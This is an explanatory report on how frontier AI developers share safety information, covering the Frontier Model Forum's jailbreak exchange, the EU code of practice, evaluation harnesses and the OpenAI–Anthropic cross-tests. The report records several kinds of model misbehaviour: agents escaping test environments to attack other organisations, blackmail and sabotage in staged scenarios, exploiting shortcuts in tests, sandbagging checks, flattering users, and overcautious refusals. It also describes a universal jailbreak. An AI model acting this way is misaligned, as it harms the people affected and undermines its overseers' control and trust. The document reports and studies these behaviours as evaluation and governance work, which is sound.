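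Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who exchange confidential information may appear to be colluding. The Forum spent a year with members' experts and lawyers defining what the companies could share and setting up legal protections. Even so, Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to a government agency.

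The 2025 announcement restricts the exchange to member firms, whereas the Forum's founding mandate also included governments and other "relevant stakeholders". Many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

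The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential and protect the companies' intellectual property. Neither the announcement nor its later update explains how the Forum would detect a leak or what penalty the company responsible would face.

### What the companies have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. It planned to publish more about these later in 2026.

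The update contains no numbers, and outsiders cannot tell how many findings the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how quickly a recipient fixed a flaw after learning about it. The Forum says the information "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety but doesn't identify a model or safeguard that changed as a result.

The examples also all concern flaws and defences, and none is a dangerous capability that a member found in its own model. This may be only because the announcement was short, but the companies' incentives could also explain it. A company reveals little by warning rivals about a jailbreak, especially if it has already fixed the flaw. A report that its unreleased model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack might be the most useful for safety, but the company has the most reason to withhold it because the warning would also show rivals how advanced the model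 is.

The most specific account of the channel in use is an April 2026 Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. It reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Unnamed sources said uncertainty about antitrust law was still limiting the exchange.

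Distillation is partly a safety problem because, as Meserole explained to Congress, the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, which US officials estimated costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of the newspaper's sources. The companies therefore had good reason to cooperate even if they cared only about revenue, so this case provides little evidence about whether they would share a finding that hurt their own sales.

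The Forum has a reasonable argument against publishing simple totals. Meserole wants information channels to favour useful signals over volume, and a company could inflate its count by sending dozens of trivial jailbreaks. Counting only serious ones would require an agreed measure of seriousness, which the Forum is drafting. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a proposed rating system for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

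A jailbreak that only helps someone take a website offline would score zero for added ability if criminals could already buy an equally good service. One that gave an attacker roughly the cyber abilities of a model without safeguards would score three. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. If members adopt it, a safety team will know at once how urgently to treat a rival's warning. The Forum could also publish how many serious jailbreaks its members had shared and fixed without revealing how any of them worked.

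### Open guidance and a closed exchange

Anyone can read the technical reports, including developers outside the Forum, but no company has to follow them. The information-sharing agreement is a contract with legal protections, but outsiders can neither use the channel nor see what is shared through it. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, and its public descriptions of the agreement mention no duty to disclose a particular finding, so a member could apparently receive every warning from the others without sharing any of its own.

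This limits how much either arrangement can build trust. A company that shares a jailbreak helps its rivals protect their models, but it doesn't necessarily learn whether they used the information. The technical reports describe how developers tend to work, but the Forum presents them as a "field-wide perspective" and rarely says which company does what. A developer can't learn from either arrangement whether a particular rival has adopted an expensive safeguard, which it would need to know before adopting one itself.

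Non-members such as xAI are at a further disadvantage because a jailbreak that works on several members' models may also work on theirs, and attackers can choose whichever developer is slowest to fix it. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole's testimony four months later mentions only the members as parties to the agreement.

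### Does the Forum publish only what its members accept?

The members pay for the Forum and sit on its board, so they might let it publish only what none of them objects to. Such a report would describe what the companies already do and omit any requirement that one of them fails to meet. Much of the capability report fits this description. It leaves the difficult choices to each developer and does not criticize any individual member for poor practice. The Forum publishes its work on safety frameworks only "following careful review", according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*.

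The report acknowledges that developers often fail to check whether benchmarks measure what they should, that there is no agreed method for estimating real risk from a simulated attack, and that testing an earlier version of a model is not yet a reliable substitute for testing the final one. A body concerned only with its members' image would probably have left these weaknesses out. But all six companies can accept them, because they are problems for the whole field and require nothing of any particular firm. A recommendation that one member publicly opposed would be a better test of whether the Forum is concerned with more than its members' image.

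The Forum's defence is partly that its member companies know things outsiders do not, and that guidance has to leave room for change while the science is young. It also consults outsiders, though this does not give them a vote. Biologists attend its working groups, and the capability report draws on work by the research organisations METR and RAND and by the British and American government AI safety institutes.

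The formal standards process offers them more. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, is running the project and aims for consensus among the participants. Meserole has publicly supported it. If the final standard requires more than the Forum's reports do, the difference will help show how much the members' control weakened those reports. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the Forum's founders are planning a separate standards body, which suggests that they want something the Forum does not provide.

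## The EU code of practice and METR's example framework

The Frontier Model Forum can only ask its members to do what they already accept, but the European Union can fine them. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is in effect a common outline for a safety framework, and most of the leading Western developers have signed it.

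### Who drafted it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them were responsible for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, and Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with international standards. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and public authorities contributed to the whole code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts went through three drafts and finished more than two months late.

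The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments on severe risks, and the final version has ten. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean the text became weaker, since drafters can merge commitments. But the third draft left out key performance indicators, which could have given outsiders common figures for comparing companies. The drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version either.

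### What the law requires, and of whom

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce severe risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

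CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. The Commission more cautiously calls the code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Act reserves the formal presumption for European harmonised standards, which are meant to eventually replace the code. The first European standards work under the Act concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models. In mid-2026 the Commission still described the code as the route most of the relevant developers were taking.

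The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter for about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. Otherwise, the chapter's duties would apply to many more companies, whose models are well behind the frontier.

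### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the full code. They include five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI, which had not published a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study, has also signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. The code therefore reaches at least one frontier developer outside the Forum.

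Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that month that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since the chapter is much more detailed than Article 55. But that detail also makes the chapter useful as a standard, because two companies can satisfy a vague duty in ways that nobody can compare.

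### One model, from risk list to report

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company must approve a framework at least two weeks before the release and, within five business days of approval, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the framework, the company explains when it will run quick tests during development, how much risk it accepts and why, which safeguards each level of danger calls for, and who is responsible. It also estimates when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of danger than its existing ones.

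The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation, which version 2 of its framework does not track. The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down several hospitals.

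The company then tests the model. The testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the likely attackers. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these tests. The company also has to bring in independent testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If the model completes 45 percent of a set of expert hacking tasks, for example, the company uses that result and its scenarios to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate".

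The company now compares the result with its own limit, say 50 percent, at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. The chapter also requires a safety margin, because the testers may have missed something or a safeguard may fail. With a margin of ten points, a result of 45 percent is too high, and the company can't release the model as it is. It limits the hacking abilities to vetted customers, adds filters and repeats the assessment. If attackers now get past the filters in only one of 200 attempts, the company may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. These numbers are invented, and the company would have to choose its own.

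The developer must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its defences should withstand insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A model less capable than one the public can already download is exempt.

By the day of release, the company sends the AI Office a model report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid. The report includes all relevant test results, how the testers obtained them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It also includes any available reports from outside testers, the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business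 days for the full one. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

This process fills several of the gaps Ziosi and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. A signatory has to look for risks beyond a fixed list, justify its limits and connect its test results to an estimate of harm. It also has to stop development if it judges the risk unacceptable, which some companies do not promise in their own policies. But a second signatory could set its limit at 70 percent, release an identical model without the extra safeguards and still claim to follow the code.

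### METR's example and other free text

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) gave companies text they could use to write a framework under the code. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and released it into the public domain. An earlier version, in English, French and Chinese, was based on the code's third draft. The most useful addition is a set of example risk tiers, the levels of danger that the code tells companies to define for themselves.

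| Risk | METR's example tier | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model solves, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours | Identity checks for users who want its advanced hacking abilities; monitoring for criminal use |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model makes a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Filters that withstand thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak |
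| Automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Before internal use, a safety argument approved by a governance board and an outside organisation |
| Sabotage by the model | The model could undermine the developer's security, safety research or monitoring | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning; human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
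| Harmful manipulation | Left for the developer to define | Left for the developer to define |

The tier for chemical and biological weapons relies on evidence from rival companies. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. The example framework presumes that a new model with similar scores on biology tests has reached it too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A fourth company could use its three rivals' decisions as a reference point without agreeing with them on the exact definition of "significant" help, but only if the companies run the tests in the same way.

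METR revised the document in November 2025 to cover California's SB 53 as well as the EU code. A key now marks whether each passage comes from the code, the California law or neither, so a company can check whether a paragraph reflects either one before deleting it. The new version also has sections on reporting the risks of models used only inside the company and on recording changes to the framework.

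METR also strengthened its warnings. In August it cautioned that the example might not fully comply with the code and that some of the safeguards might be too weak for their risk tier. In November it added that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Signatories of the code promise a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the example unchanged would, in METR's view, fall short. The example is more useful as a starting point, but its influence is hard to trace because its public-domain licence lets developers borrow from it without giving credit.

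The AI Standards Lab, a group that helps write AI standards, gave away similar text before METR did. In 2024 it published the catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, which describes ways general-purpose AI can cause harm and methods of managing them. The group put the catalogue in the public domain so that standards committees could copy entries directly, and kept it independent of any particular law. METR's example instead shows how the parts of one company's policy fit together. Several of the catalogue's contributors later worked on Stelling, Yang and colleagues' *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which compared the code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing.

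Since January 2026, SB 53 has separately required developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no public reasons when they weakened their frameworks in 2025, but the law would now require them to do so. A framework must also describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as METR quotes the law. The company must therefore make its position on standards public, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

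### What rivals can see

The code should make the companies' documents easier to compare, because signatories have to cover the same topics. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) puts the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next to the code's measures in one table, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) does the same for safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the versions in these tables before the code was final, and Meta never signed it, so the code can be used to compare even policies that weren't written to fit it.

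The problem is that the best evidence goes to the regulator, which has to keep it confidential.

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What rivals and the public get |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text | A summary, where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks |
| Model report | The full report, including test results and samples | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
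| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | Copies on request | No required disclosure |

Companies may remove information from the summaries if it is commercially sensitive or would weaken a safeguard if disclosed. A rival could therefore learn that a company judged its model's hacking abilities acceptable, but not the model's score or the company's limit.

Rivals may learn more from outside testers. After release, signatories have to give independent testers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. A company must not punish testers who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues had found no comparable promise in the companies' own frameworks.

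The code requires little direct cooperation. Its introductory principles recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and of agreements to exchange information, but none of the ten commitments obliges a company to do either. Signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. They must also update a model report if a serious incident involving a similar model, including a competitor's, undermines their case for safety, but they can do this only if they hear about the incident.

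The rules on reusing evidence show the same limit. A company can skip some of the work for a new model if that model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a rival's model only if the company has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights. Developers of closed models do not give competitors their weights, so a company will mostly compare a new model with its own older ones.

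### Enforcement since August 2026

Rivals can't read each other's full reports, so they have to trust the AI Office to catch a company that cheats. If they trust it, fines can serve as the penalty in the game described earlier.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office will first try technical discussions with companies. If these fail, it can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards or order a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,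 as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright.

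In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, after AI agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, which gives companies little assurance that the AI Office would notice a rival's lapse.

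In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In 2025, the chairs had asked for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a separate unit to follow developments at the frontier, which they said was nobody's job in the AI Office.

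*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry has also started a dispute about the law's scope. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official has answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, seem to go further: a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and developers must manage its risks throughout. If the lawyers are right, the code's provisions on development would depend much more on the signatories' goodwill.

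The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as late as January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

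## Shared evaluation software and the cross-tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU code largely lets companies choose their own tests and software, so two developers can still run the same benchmark and get scores that aren't comparable, a problem the Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged.

Each company runs its tests with an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model tasks and tools and scores the results. One harness might let the model search the web and run code, while another lets it only write text. The number of attempts can affect the score just as much. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem one time in ten. A company that allows one attempt can expect to report a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success can expect to report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

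### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

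The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol solved all six levels.

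Many reports of Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW also published this comparison before pointing out the mistake. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 percent. That improvement is still large, but 37 points smaller.

Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. A safety team that wants to know what a determined attacker could do with a model should usually look at the higher score, because the attacker can build a good harness too. Anyone comparing two companies' models needs to test both with the same harness.

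Budgets and scoring rules can change a result just as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Two companies could run METR's tasks in the same way and still get estimates that differ by a factor of two if only one checked for cheating.

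### Open software for running the same test

Inspect, which UK AISI released as open-source software in 2024, lets different teams run the same test in the same way. Each test, called a task, combines a set of problems with a solver and a scorer. The solver is the procedure the model follows to attempt each problem, which can be a single prompt or a long loop of reasoning and tool use. The scorer checks whether the attempt succeeded, for example by comparing the answer with a key or having another model grade it. Inspect also logs the prompts, tool calls, answers and scores.

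Suppose a team at Anthropic writes a task in which a model has to break into a small web server and find a hidden password. The team shares the code, a packaged copy of the server and the scorer that checks the password. A team at OpenAI can then run the task by naming its own model in the command. It can also substitute a different solver, and the log records the change. The two teams still have to agree on which solver gives both models a fair chance.

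METR's Task Standard was an earlier and narrower attempt. It set a common format for a task's computer environment, instructions and scoring, but let whoever ran the test choose the agent, the program through which the model acts. A second team could reuse the task without rewriting it, but its score might not be comparable because its agent was better. METR ran its tasks on its own platform, Vivaria, and later moved to Inspect. OpenAI praises METR for reporting the change and testing models again under the new setup, so that readers would not mistake a difference in software for a difference between models. METR also uses the same small set of agent programs within each batch of results. METR, an independent evaluator, and a government institute now run tests on the same software, so each can more easily check the other's work.

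Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025 and built on Inspect, tests models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company that employs it. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and another scores the conversation. UK AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another company can reuse the descriptions on its own model, but the auditor improvises, so no two models face exactly the same conversation. Petri is therefore better for discovering bad behaviour than for measuring small differences between companies' models.

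### The cross-tests of summer 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly in June and early July 2025, before Petri's release, by each running its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

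The testers used the other company's public API, so neither company had to hand over its weights or an unreleased model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models because they would have blocked parts of the tests. The companies also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

| What the test examined | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
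| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the main test, mostly because of grading errors |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused as many as 70 percent; o3 refused far fewer but invented more |
| Deception in 13 staged scenarios | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
| Helping a user do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
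| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4 percent of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1 percent |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 resorted to it in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent, in a version modified for these two |
| Sabotage without being noticed | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they worked better with Anthropic's software |

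Anthropic did much of its testing with an auditing agent, a forerunner of Petri. The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude then graded them, usually without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI ran each of its 13 deception scenarios 100 times. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result.

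Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but every model did something worrying in at least some simulations. All the models flattered users, and some encouraged people who seemed delusional. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. This finding is more credible because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

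### Why the results were hard to compare

Each company's software suited its own models. In many of its tests, Anthropic wrote tool commands into the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's built-in mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic also had no way to preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns, the same kind of omission that later lowered Sol's scores on the puzzle games. Bowman and colleagues think such problems explain most of Claude's higher success rate at sabotage, which on its own would have made Claude look like the more dangerous model.

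The test scenarios tended to favour the rival's models. OpenAI had developed most of its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A rival's model could look safer than it was because nobody had searched for situations where it behaved badly.

Grading was another source of error. For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI gave the models about 20 disguised versions of each of 60 prohibited questions and had a program score the answers. In one test prompt, a landlord wanted a respectable excuse for turning away families and disabled tenants. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, but the program counted this as a failure. The program made such mistakes with every model, though more often with Claude, and OpenAI found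 them only because its staff read a large number of answers.

To make one comparison fairer, OpenAI also tested its models without the separate layer of developer instructions that they accept and Claude's models do not. In a test of whether a maths tutor could resist students' attempts to get the full solution, this layer raised o3's score above 0.98. Leaving it out made the comparison less representative of how businesses use OpenAI's models.

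Both companies warned against treating the results as precise comparisons or as estimates of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. Anthropic added that its absolute scores meant little because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

The two companies relied mostly on their own in-house software, with minimal changes, and did not adopt a common harness. OpenAI did adapt StrongREJECT, a published jailbreak benchmark, and designed its deception scenarios with Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator. Anthropic was also working to release its sabotage test, its blackmail scenarios and its auditing agent. But an outsider could not have repeated the whole exercise from the two reports.

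OpenAI found the cross-tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardised software would make another round easier. Anthropic expected coordinated tests to remain a small part of its work, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

The cross-tests did less to build trust than the publicity suggested. Each company got first-hand evidence about a rival's models, which is better than taking the rival's word. But the models were already on sale, so the findings couldn't affect the decision to release them. The companies had also relaxed some filters for the tests, so they learned little about the full set of safeguards customers would encounter.

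### Musk's proposal to test models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise. In July 2026 Fortune reported a much larger proposal from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. The leading companies would hold a call about safety every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company raised a security problem that the model's developer was not addressing.

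Musk went further at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, saying that every leading developer should run its safety tests on all the others' models as soon as possible, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the main Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the tests would take place before release. Musk conceded the arrangement might not be perfect but argued that it would make finding problems far more likely, and said his rivals had not accepted it.

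Developers have practical reasons to hesitate over cross-testing. If eight companies each tested the other seven, one full round would involve 56 pairings, and Anthropic found the logistics demanding with one partner. A week or two is also short, since the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of this kind. A common harness would help because each company could package its tests once for everybody.

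The commercial obstacles are harder to remove. Early access would show competitors what a new model can do and roughly when it will launch. A competitor could also exaggerate a problem to delay the release, and the developer could dismiss a real problem as exaggerated. Independent evaluators avoid most of this conflict. OpenAI has agreed to give four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

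### What a test report should disclose

Others can use a test result only if they know how the tester got it. OpenAI argues in its May 2026 playbook that the right harness depends on the claim being tested. To find out the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that the expected kind of attacker could carry out.

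OpenAI wants a report on an advanced model to disclose six things, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- enough about the tasks to show which skill or behaviour they measure
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost
- the methods the testers used to draw out the model's abilities
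- the checks they made for anything that could distort the score, and how these affected the result

The budget matters because a low success rate can still be dangerous. If a model completes a cyberattack in only 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which a criminal gang could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it.

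The checks should cover cheating, refusals, faulty questions, answers the model has already seen and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the control runs. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they would seem from the score alone.

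A more specialised reporting standard, STREAM, already exists for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used it to compare three companies' reports. OpenAI's list applies to any subject and focuses more on agents, whose results depend heavily on the harness.

The playbook would have helped readers of the 2025 cross-tests, but in it OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and models' tendencies to misbehave, which is most of what the two companies had examined. OpenAI also asks outside testers to run its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. A competitor could reasonably object that software built by OpenAI might suit OpenAI's models best, just as Anthropic's software suited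 Claude.

No company has to follow the playbook, but OpenAI hopes it will inform formal standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the same disclosures alongside the company's support for the Appia Foundation, which plans to write open assessment criteria for the whole AI industry.

### Why some tests have to stay private

An open test can lose its value when its questions and answers are online. A model trained on text from the internet may have seen them and can recall an answer without having the skill being tested, and a model that can browse may look the answer up. OpenAI advises testers to prefer private or newly written tasks and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it tries to solve it.

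Companies can still share the software and keep the questions private. ARC Prize did something similar with Astra, whose scores come from a "semi-private" set of games. But private questions are harder for outsiders to check, and many benchmarks contain errors, such as missing files, wrong answers or requirements left out of the instructions. Rivals would have to trust whoever keeps the questions to find these errors.

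Tests of the most dangerous abilities are harder to share because the material could help an attacker. Anthropic published part of a conversation in which GPT-4.1 explained how to prepare a biological weapon, but removed the name of the agent and all five steps. Readers can see that the model complied, but they can't tell whether its instructions would have worked. OpenAI's safety team would need the full text to judge how serious the failure was.

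An evaluation harness can be as dangerous as the questions it runs. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Its experts then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there from one turn to the next. Anyone who obtained that harness would have had a working attack tool.

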